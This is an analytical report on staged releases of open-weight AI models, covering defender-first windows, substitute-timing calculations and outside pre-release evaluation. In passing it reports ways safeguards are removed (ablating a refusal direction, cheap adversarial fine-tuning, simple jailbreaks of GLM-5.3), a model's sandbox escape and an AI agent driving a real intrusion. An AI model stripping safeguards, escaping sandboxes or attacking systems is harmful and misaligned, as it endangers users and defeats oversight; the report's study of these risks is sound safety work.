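Some developers wait much longer. Elon Musk's company xAI opened Grok-2 to users in August 2024 and published its weights in August 2025, after replacing it with Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 in July. Musk said at the time that Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months. Grok-1 doesn't quite fit this pattern, because xAI published its weights in March 2024, several days before announcing its successor.

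A developer could learn far more from a year of hosted use than from eleven days. It can see what people try to do with the model, how often they get past its safeguards, and which of its abilities cause trouble. If xAI had published such a record and explained how it affected the decision to release the weights, the year would have been a strong example of a stage. But Musk promised to publish Grok 3 after a certain amount of time, without naming any test it had to pass first.

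Age can still be a rough guide to marginal risk. By August 2025, people could already download stronger models than Grok-2, such as DeepSeek-R1, so Grok-2's weights probably added little danger. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. If that gap holds, a leading closed model will usually have an open-weight equal by the time it is a year old. A model that its developer replaces after three months usually won't have one yet, so publishing its weights could give everyone a new ability even though the developer considers it obsolete. The marginal risk depends on whether people can already download an adequate substitute, which the developer can check directly instead of relying on the model's age.

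xAI avoided some of the risk of an early release by waiting, but the risk was low mainly because of what other developers had published in the meantime. A rater who credited xAI for a staged release would therefore be crediting it for those developers' work.

### The sequence that Thinking Machines proposed

Thinking Machines, the developer of the Inkling models, has proposed a fuller sequence that would give several kinds of access before full publication, each for its own purpose.

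| Kind of access | Purpose | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted use, for selected defenders | Find weaknesses, repair systems and anticipate misuse | Monitor, restrict or end access |
| Monitored general use | See how people misuse the model before the controls come off | Monitor, restrict or end access |
| Hosted fine-tuning, for vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks | Monitor, restrict or end access |
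| White-box access, for vetted safety researchers | Study the model's inner workings and how it fails | Depends on who holds the weights |
| Published weights | Let anyone run, study and adapt the model | Publish a warning or a better version |

Thinking Machines gives reasons for the less familiar rows. Hosted fine-tuning would allow work like that of the winners of a US government competition for automated cyber defence, who had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. White-box access lets researchers see and alter the numbers inside a model. In research of this kind on open-weight models, researchers found that they could remove a model's tendency to refuse by changing a single direction in its internal activity, which showed how shallow refusals are.

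White-box access raises the same problem Meta had with LLaMA. If researchers work on the developer's machines, the developer can revoke their access. If they copy the weights to their own machines, the arrangement is a gated download, and one careless recipient can leak the weights and end the staged release. A rater who sees "vetted white-box access" in a release plan should ask where the weights will be kept.

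Thinking Machines also acknowledges that widening access lets more defenders learn by working with capable models, but each time lets in more people who might misuse them. Moving slowly doesn't solve this, because defences built around an old model may be of little use against a new one. The company concludes that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

The company proposes choosing, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. This rule is sensible but so far incomplete. The company says it still had to work out what evidence justifies moving to the next step, how much uncertainty is acceptable, which changes in a model should pause progress, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It planned to publish a more detailed framework, with access criteria and stop conditions, as it learned from Inkling and later models. A rater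 should look for that framework before scoring the company, because without those answers two people could follow the rule and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

The company also did not present Inkling as having gone through the whole sequence. The sequence is a plan for models that would add material risk, and the company had judged that Inkling added none.

### How to tell a stage from a delay

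The test is based on how an interval can improve the developer's decision, at the end of it, about whether to publish. It can do so only if someone looks for problems and the developer is prepared to act on what they find. If nobody looks, the developer knows no more than at the start and has no new reason to decide differently. If people look but no result would change the plan, the decision is the same as it would have been on the first day.

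The tester need not work for the developer or have any agreement with it. UK AISI, CAISI and Artificial Analysis all did useful work during Moonshot's previews. But general use is not the same as testing, because millions of people may try a model without anyone measuring whether it can break into a network. A rater should be able to name who tested the model, what they tested for, and when they reported.

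The developer can choose the stop condition, but should set it before the results are in and must apply it before releasing the weights. For example, Moonshot could have written that it would publish K3 on July 27 unless a credible tester showed that the model could take full control of the target on, say, five or more ExploitBench tasks. K3 did so on none, so the weights would have come out on the same day, and outsiders would have known that the release depended on the assessment.

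With a fixed date, testers know how long they have and software maintainers can plan for the release. July 27 was a problem because Moonshot attached no condition to it. A developer can announce a date and a condition together.

One objection to setting thresholds in advance is that nobody can list every bad finding. A threshold for hacking would not have caught K3's escape from its sandbox. This is a good reason to supplement the thresholds with a general provision, such as naming a person who can postpone the release and must publish the reasons for going ahead after a serious finding. The thresholds are still useful because without them the developer can look at the results and then decide that the results were acceptable.

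Some developers probably have stop conditions that they keep private, and publishing an exact threshold might help their rivals or invite testers to argue over results very close to it. But a condition that nobody outside the developer has seen can't support a public grade. The developer could show it to the rater in confidence before testing begins.

By this test, Kimi K3's preview only half qualifies as a stage, because two governments looked for problems but Moonshot had named nothing that would stop the release. K3.1 Pro came closer because Moonshot had stated a principle and had already changed the model, though Moonshot itself would judge whether the principle was met. Grok-2's year of hosted use was only a delay, as far as the public record shows. OPT-175B and LLaMA were offered through research access programmes, with no announced decision for the research to inform.

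A delay alone can still protect people if defenders use it to repair their systems before the weights come out. This benefit doesn't depend on the developer changing its mind, and it requires different evidence. A rater would need to see which defenders had access and what they had repaired by the release date.

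## How much protection can a delay buy?

Withholding a model slows only people who can't get the same capability another way. A government agency or a wealthy criminal group may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program has few of these options. If attackers get around a delay sooner than defenders do, the delay mainly slows the defenders.

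### Who gets a substitute first

Commey quantifies this worry by assuming that, while a developer withholds a model, each group finds an adequate substitute at its own constant rate per year, λ (lambda). The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). In the baseline case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years.

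At these rates, after the model has been withheld for one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the model on the first day would have raised both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Defenders gain more because they were less likely to have a substitute while the model was withheld.

Commey also adds up the time each group spends with the capability, giving later years less weight. The total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where ρ (rho) is the discount rate. Under restriction, with the baseline ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Because this total rises with λ at any discount rate, adversaries get more discounted time with the capability than defenders under restriction whenever they find substitutes faster.

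The result reverses if defenders are faster than adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders have a rate of 1.5, and a release adds 82 points for adversaries after a year but only 22 for defenders. Nobody has measured either rate, so a rater can't use the calculation to determine which case applies to a real model.

### Why fast adversaries don't settle the question

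Even if sophisticated adversaries are faster, immediate release may still be worse. Many people who would misuse a model would do so only if it were easy to get, and would never steal weights or train a copy. Commey calls them opportunistic adversaries. Their rate of finding substitutes is close to zero, so a release gives them almost the whole capability at once, and a delay works best against them.

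Attackers may also get more out of the model than defenders. If a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, releasing it can help attackers more than defenders even if most attackers would soon have had a substitute. Commey also adds a one-time penalty to every open-weight release, because nobody can recall the weights.

In the baseline case with everything included, a defender-first window does better than immediate release, even though adversaries are the faster group. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading that as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with default safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations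 tried, not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, the share for permanent control rose to 32%.

The baseline also assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though experts can remove them. That figure may be too high for some models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Many casual users would also never try such techniques. But if safeguards deter fewer people than Commey assumed, the case for delay is stronger.

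### The race that defenders have to win

Suppose the public gets the weights τ (tau) years after selected defenders get the model. The delay gives those defenders a head start only if they finish deploying protection, including installing any fixes, before the public release and before adversaries obtain a substitute.

Let μ (mu) be the rate at which defenders finish deploying, so that an average deployment takes 1/μ years, and let λ now be the adversaries' rate only. The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives the chance that defenders finish at that moment and are still ahead. Adding up all the moments from 0 to τ gives the probability of a head start:

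P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that the defenders finish first.

With λ = 0.95 (Commey's baseline) and μ = 2 (an average deployment time of six months), the fraction is 0.678. For a window of 11 days, τ is 0.030 and the bracket is 0.085, so P is about 6%. For a window of 264 days, τ is 0.723 and the bracket is 0.882, so P is about 60%.

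These are the lengths of Kimi K3's preview and GPT-2's staged release, used here only to give a sense of scale. Neither was a defender-first window in this sense. Anyone, including attackers, could use Kimi K3 during its preview.

The answer depends heavily on how fast defenders work:

| Average time to deploy protection | μ | 11 days | 14 days | 264 days | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
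| 1 year | 1 | 3% | 4% | 39% | 51% |
| 6 months | 2 | 6% | 7% | 60% | 68% |
| 3 months | 4 | 11% | 14% | 79% | 81% |
| 1 month | 12 | 30% | 36% | 93% | 93% |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 54% | 62% | 96% | 96% |

Commey considers values of μ from 1 to 4, with a baseline of 2.5, so the last two rows assume faster defenders than Commey does.

The adversaries' speed hardly matters in a short window. If they found substitutes four times as fast, the 6% chance for an 11-day window would barely change, while the 60% chance for a 264-day window would fall to 34%. When τ is small, P is roughly μ × τ, so doubling the defenders' speed helps about as much as doubling the length of the window. Extra time adds little once the window is long. With μ = 2, extending the window from 264 days to forever raises the chance only from 60% to 68%, because adversaries find substitutes first in the remaining cases.

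Commey chose all of these rates to illustrate how the quantities interact and did not estimate them from data. The formula also treats deployment as one event that either succeeds or fails, although real defenders protect some systems early and others late or badly. It therefore somewhat understates the value of short windows. Defenders who start two weeks early and finish a day after the release count as a failure, but they may still finish two weeks sooner than they otherwise would have.

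### How soon substitutes arrive

The best public evidence on substitutes concerns hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones. Both ends of that range come from GLM-5.2, released in June. It did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short hacking tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on longer attacks against simulated networks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

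Other testers got similar results. CAISI (2026) also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. In December, UK AISI judged that its July estimate had broadly held, while the hacking ability of the models people could download had risen.

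UK AISI gave several reasons for caution about the July figures. It had only a few simulated networks, so it trusted the short tasks more. When a model stalled partway through an attack, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. They also hadn't tuned their methods to get the most out of the open-weight models, so these may be slightly closer to the frontier than the results suggest. Estimates that use public tests may instead understate the gap. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

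The hacking figures are also weak evidence about other dangers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, gives an average lag of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026. A rater would need a separate estimate of how long a delay can protect against biological misuse.

Commey warns that a lag between release dates, such as the one UK AISI reports, is not the same as the time an attacker needs to obtain a substitute. An attacker who steals a model may have it sooner, and one who lacks the hardware for a new open-weight model may have it much later. A single release also gives many attackers a substitute on the same day, whereas the formula assumes that they find one independently at a constant rate. If UK AISI's lag of four to seven months were nevertheless used as the average wait, λ would be 1.7 to 3. With μ = 2, the chance of a head start from a 264-day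 window would fall from 60% to between 39% and 50%, while the chance from an 11-day window would stay at about 6%.

UK AISI measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, but a developer deciding whether to hold back an open-weight model needs to know when someone else will publish an equally capable one. That can happen much sooner. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Forty-one days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 in both of the hacking tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2 for six months, most of that delay would have protected people only from attackers who couldn't run the much larger Kimi K3.

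### Private warnings, and early access to Mythos

Computer security has long had a similar practice. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Thinking Machines compares early model access for defenders to this practice. Economists have studied how long the researcher should wait, and Commey notes that the problem has the same structure as timing a model's release. During the wait, someone else may discover the flaw, just as an adversary may find a substitute for a model, and the wait is useful only if the maker produces a fix.

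The comparison has limits. The maker responsible for a single flaw can usually be identified, and one fix can remove the flaw. But a model that finds flaws threatens so many programs that no developer can warn everyone affected, and no single fix ends the danger.

The largest attempt to apply the idea to a model began on April 7, 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, withheld it from commercial release, and started Project Glasswing to use it for defense. Fasano and colleagues write that Glasswing let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. They consider GLM-5.3 a similar model, and Z.ai published its weights in late August. The head start over people who depend on downloadable models therefore lasted a little under five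 months, which is within UK AISI's range. Anthropic could not have extended it, because another company's release ended it.

Ten thousand discoveries are strong evidence that the defenders used their access, but weaker evidence of protection, because a discovered flaw is still open to attack until someone fixes it and users install the fix. A published fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw is.

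Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this danger with GLM-5.3. They gave it security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published in its code but not yet sent to users. Within 48 hours, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it. The method worked on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, and cost about $1,000 in computing for each. The same approach failed against Google Chrome. The Firefox work as a whole cost over $100,000, and the attacks on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

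The time defenders need in a defender-first window should therefore be counted until users have installed the update. A window that ends with thousands of published but uninstalled fixes could leave some people worse off. Early access also can't deal with flaws that developers find and fix later. Faster updates help with both problems, and because μ matters as much as τ in a short window, they may do more good than a longer delay. In July 2026, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check AI-assisted discoveries and pass them to defenders, but Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on repair times.

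Choosing which defenders get early access is also a problem. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued at the launch of GLM-5.3 that restricted access like that for Mythos leaves out open-source developers and small security teams. The objection is reasonable, since attackers can target systems the chosen defenders did not cover. It also applies to Z.ai's own two weeks of access for selected partners, though for a much shorter time.

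### When a delay gets in the defenders' way

The strongest recent case against withholding weights is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The response team had to reconstruct what an AI agent had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused to help because their safeguards treated the real attack commands in those records as an attack. The team turned to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

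OpenAI's investigation found that one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, mainly drove the intrusion. No outsider could download that model. The attacking side already had a powerful model, while the defenders had trouble using the commercial ones. This is close to the situation in which Commey finds that withholding another model deprives defenders of its value without making the attacker less capable.

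Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only weeks earlier, so with a two-month delay the team would have had to find another tool. DeepSeek V4-Pro was a possible alternative, but nobody has reported testing other models on the same evidence, so it isn't clear how much the team depended on GLM-5.2. Commey cautions that the incident does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in.

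Defenders can get a model that works in an emergency without it being released to everyone. Commey suggests giving incident responders a vetted copy to keep on their own machines, or letting identified responders switch a hosted service into an emergency mode with detailed logging. Hugging Face itself recommended that commercial services keep their safeguards and that defenders have a self-hosted model ready. But these arrangements have to exist before an attack, and while a large technology company might be approved for access in time, a small hospital probably wouldn't be.

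Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues for openness on the grounds that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If so, the hospital needs a long delay, and an 11-day one would do very little for it. It would also need someone to install protection on its behalf during the delay, or it would be no better defended at the end.

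### When the length deserves credit

A rater should give a delay some credit for its length alone when the people who would misuse the model have no adequate substitute, because each day then postpones opportunistic misuse even if defenders do nothing. The credit should cover only the days before a substitute appears, and the rater should weigh it against what defenders lose by not having the model. A delay of months can matter, but one of eleven days postpones very little misuse.

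A developer who claims to have given defenders a head start also needs to show that defenders had the model and had enough time to deploy something. A window of several months makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. If the window was days or weeks, its length is almost no evidence for the claim. At Commey's baseline rate for adversaries, a two-week window gives an even chance of a head start only if defenders deploy in about 20 days on average.

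Short windows should therefore earn credit for what people did with them. Commey suggests tying a window to results such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of widely used open-source components, and help for organisations that couldn't deploy protection alone. Without records of these results, Commey writes, outsiders can't distinguish a head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

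Z.ai used its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 to have partners evaluate the model and, as Axios reported, to strengthen its controls. Those are reasons to credit Z.ai for testing and safeguards work. To also earn credit for a defender-first window, Z.ai would have to show which systems its partners had protected by the day it published the weights.

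## What should outside evaluators be able to do before release?

Z.ai's partners had two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before anyone could download it. What testers can learn in that time depends on which version of the model they get, whether they can retrain it, and whether they are free to report what they find.

Testing the version that customers will use makes sense for a hosted model. But some users of an open-weight model will train away its refusals, and some will go on to train it in the skills they want.

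Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had been estimating the harm from open-weight models by how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would change that version. One of their tests asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts scored roughly 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had retrained for the study beat the experts. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have missed this capability.

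Retraining a model to remove its safeguards may cost only tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). People can also weaken safeguards by deleting parts of the model, merging it with another, or compressing it to run on smaller machines, which many users do for ordinary reasons. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without such tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that improve a score without protecting anyone.

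Tests of the guarded version are still useful because most people never modify a model. Someone in distress who talks to an app built on an open-weight model will probably encounter its default behaviour, so the default version is the right one to test for that risk. Testers need the version an attacker would make when they assess weapons and hacking risks.

### How deep the access should go

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access that outside evaluators might get, each including everything in the one before it.

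| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can do with the model | Send requests, read its reasoning, use a helpful-only version, turn filters on and off | Fine-tune it on their own data, see how probable it found each word | See and change its internal activity, fine-tune it towards any goal they define |
| What the developer tells them | The system prompt, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal results | How it ran its internal tests | Full internal reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data |
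| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Level 1 access is not enough for an open-weight model that might be dangerous. A helpful-only version shows what the model can do without its refusals, but not what someone could train it to do afterwards. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning access is especially valuable when users will be able to modify the model. They suggest Level 3 when the decision to release depends on the results, as it does in a real staged release.

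The usual objection to deep access, that testers could leak or copy trade secrets, is much weaker when the developer plans to publish the weights within weeks. Testers may be able to work out a closed model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words, but publishing the weights would reveal these anyway. Some risk remains, because an early leak would take away the developer's choice not to publish, and the training data and the helpful-only version may stay private permanently. The developer can reduce the risk of a leak by offering fine-tuning as a service, as Thinking Machines does with Tinker, which lets customers choose their own data, training goals and training procedure.

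Internal test results help outside evaluators find what the company missed and tell whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that someone tested it badly. Sometimes evaluators get very little of this information. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's. That was better than nothing, but METR could not use it to find a mistake in OpenAI's work.

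Testers should also choose their own methods. If the developer picks the questions, testers can correct the developer's answers but will probably miss dangers the developer never thought of.

The tested model has to be close to the published one. A model can change a good deal in its last month of development, so the results of a long evaluation may apply to an older version. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and judged its abilities to be similar to those of the finished model. It makes sense for testers to start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final weights.

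### How long testing takes

Charnock and colleagues found that practices ranged from no access before release, to less than a week of access, to assessments lasting more than 20 business days. They write that in three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but don't have time to design new tests, build tools around the model or repeat a failed run.

In the public record, outside evaluators have usually had only a short time with closed models before release. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had a version of GPT-4.5 for seven days, and UK AISI had Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. The longest well-documented case on that list is GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release and evaluated for three weeks. An AI model did much of the research for the list, and miclchen advises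 readers to check the original documents.

A rater shouldn't simply count the testers a developer names. Apollo Research, for example, first received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and declined to give any formal assessment. Apollo was right to say so instead of publishing a weak result, but a rater who gave credit for Apollo's access would be rewarding a test that produced no conclusion.

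Open-weight models probably need more testing time than closed ones, since testers may have to collect data and retrain the model before measuring it. Recent open-weight releases have allowed fewer than 20 business days. Kimi K3's eleven-day preview included seven, and Z.ai's two weeks included ten.

Testers can do much of the work while the developer is still finishing the model, so 20 business days of testing need not delay the release by a full four weeks. A delay that long matters to a developer whose rivals may publish a better model in the meantime.

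### Who controls the findings

Testers who can't publish are of limited use to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors, which few developers have done. OpenAI offers to pay assessors regardless of their results. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI describes this review as a check for confidentiality and accuracy. METR and Apollo Research have published reports after such a review.

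Under these terms, an assessor of an open-weight model would need permission to report the most important results, those from adversarial fine-tuning, even after the release. The excerpts treat the outputs of any non-public model version as confidential. Releasing the weights lifts that rule for the released version but not for the fine-tuned one, because the developer never publishes it. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the terms for gpt-oss may have been different.

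Z.ai reported more generous terms in its 2025 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI developers on safety. The company said it gave outside evaluators a helpful-only or base version of the model with no limit on the number of requests, and let them publish after release without asking permission.

It is reasonable for a developer to have some control over what evaluators publish. An evaluator who has found a working method for making a weapon shouldn't publish it. The developer can ask evaluators to remove such details and correct factual errors without having the power to block their conclusions.

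### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains the most detailed public rules on these matters. Companies that sign the code commit to following it. The European Commission explains that the safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

Appendix 3.4 sets out what any team evaluating a model should get, whether it works for the company or not:

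- access suited to the test, including the model's internal activity where appropriate and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as an example of what suits most risks and methods;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help.

Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified independent evaluators to take part, with the same kinds of access and support. They need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The company may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their permission.

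One of the two situations in which a company can do without outside evaluators is when it has looked for qualified ones early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception, which matters more for open weights, covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that add no material risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario, and there must be no known difference in its safeguards or in what people can do with it that would materially increase the risk.

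If a company publishes the weights of an approved hosted model, the benchmark scores stay the same, but publication removes the monitoring and lets anyone retrain the model. The exception should therefore not apply to a dangerous model.

A company might instead choose a rival's open-weight model as the reference. The *Code of Practice* requires the company to know enough about that model, and being able to download the weights may not give it that knowledge. Showing that a release adds little marginal risk therefore does not automatically exempt the release from outside testing.

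The rules are weaker on publication. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. They may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 set no such limit for testing before release. A signatory must still tell the EU's AI Office how outside evaluators influenced its decision and attach any reports they made, as far as confidentiality allows.

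### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" rather than to safety, as reported in Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and set no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, also said "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

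The July delay looks much more like a stage than the June one because OpenAI gave a safety reason for it and later published a detailed account of its tests. OpenAI also had a threshold to test against, the "High" capability level in its safety framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports whether an attacker could train the model up to that level. This comes close to a stop condition, although the card doesn't explicitly state that a High result would have cancelled the release.

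Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To remove refusals from the larger of the two gpt-oss models, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. It kept its general ability. To raise its skills, they trained one version on biology and web browsing and another on 264 hacking challenges. Early results had shown that the model was worst at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so they created extra training material for that task.

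The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. The biology version generally outscored the open-weight models it was compared with, though sometimes by less than the margin of error, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. The hacking version barely improved. No model tested, including this one, could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks, even with hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

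These results estimate the worst case, but a real attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that they used simple tools, and that they did not restore the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it really was, so this omission doesn't undermine the case for release. But they warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because small steps by different developers could add up to a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

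### What the outside experts reviewed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review this method: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has published on AI hacking. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details about the data and methods, and a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

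Some of the changes affected the tests. OpenAI added training data on laboratory procedures, created a new test from procedures not available online, replaced an outdated virology test, and tried a stronger set-up for the hacking tasks. Other changes made the report clearer, for example by separating failures caused by refusals from those caused by inability.

OpenAI explained why it declined the three remaining urgent recommendations:

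| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and use the best one | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain |
| Stop using one test of laboratory procedures as part of the danger threshold, because it covers real risks imperfectly | The test gave a signal that no other test provided |
| Measure how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse | Closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would reveal little |

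The last recommendation is the most relevant to marginal risk, since an attacker may turn to an open-weight model because a closed one has refused. OpenAI gives a reasonable answer but also concedes that harmless stand-in questions can't measure this danger. The model card includes no reasons for declining the other eight recommendations, which the reviewers considered less urgent.

Outsiders who review a developer's methods without testing the model can notice missing data, a weak set-up or an unfair comparison. They can't check whether the reported scores are right, and they are unlikely to discover an ability that nobody measured. OpenAI argues that a review suited gpt-oss better because few organisations outside the major AI companies could do adversarial fine-tuning on that scale. That is a good reason not to ask outsiders to repeat the training, but it doesn't justify keeping the retrained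 model from them, because testing it takes far less computing power.

In biology, OpenAI let an outside group, SecureBio, test a retrained version of the model directly, using standard tests, longer design tasks and manual attempts to get dangerous help. According to OpenAI's model card, this version generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio had not retrained, but was less reliable and thorough than o3. Wallace and colleagues, describing four of the automated tests, put it about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the card covers more kinds of task, but both are OpenAI's summaries of SecureBio's work. The card describes no direct outside test of the hacking version.

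SecureBio's comparison also covered only one competing model. Two more open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after it had finished. OpenAI ran its own comparison and found that they had caught up with gpt-oss. The outside evidence therefore showed that gpt-oss was ahead of the best open-weight model available when SecureBio tested it. The conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance dangerous biological abilities depended on OpenAI's own later work. A rater can credit OpenAI for an unusually open method review and for direct outside testing in biology, but should not record the whole safety case as independently tested.

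### What Thinking Machines disclosed about Inkling

Thinking Machines relied more on direct testing by its four outside organisations. Scale AI looked for rule violations. Handshake AI's work on vulnerable users covered suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tested whether Inkling would help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that Inkling could tell it was being tested.

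According to the company, the testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open-weight models allow. It also says that where they examined safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models. The company's post combines the four sets of findings in one sentence, so readers can't tell which organisation reached which conclusion. The safeguard comparison is also a low standard for FAR.AI's part of the work, because attackers can remove the safeguards from all these models.

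The post doesn't state how long the testers had, whether they could use a helpful-only version or fine-tune the model, or whether they were free to publish. How much weight the result deserves depends on these details. It is strong evidence about Inkling's weapons and hacking capabilities if FAR.AI had a month with a helpful-only version, but mainly a measure of how well Inkling refuses if FAR.AI had three days with the ordinary chat version.

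Thinking Machines also did its own adversarial fine-tuning, training versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. It found that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to other open-weight models. The post doesn't describe also training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI had done. This difference may be modest, since Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their biology version came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Still, Thinking Machines promotes Inkling as a model that people can customise, so a worst-case test should include the kind of specialist training its customers can do.

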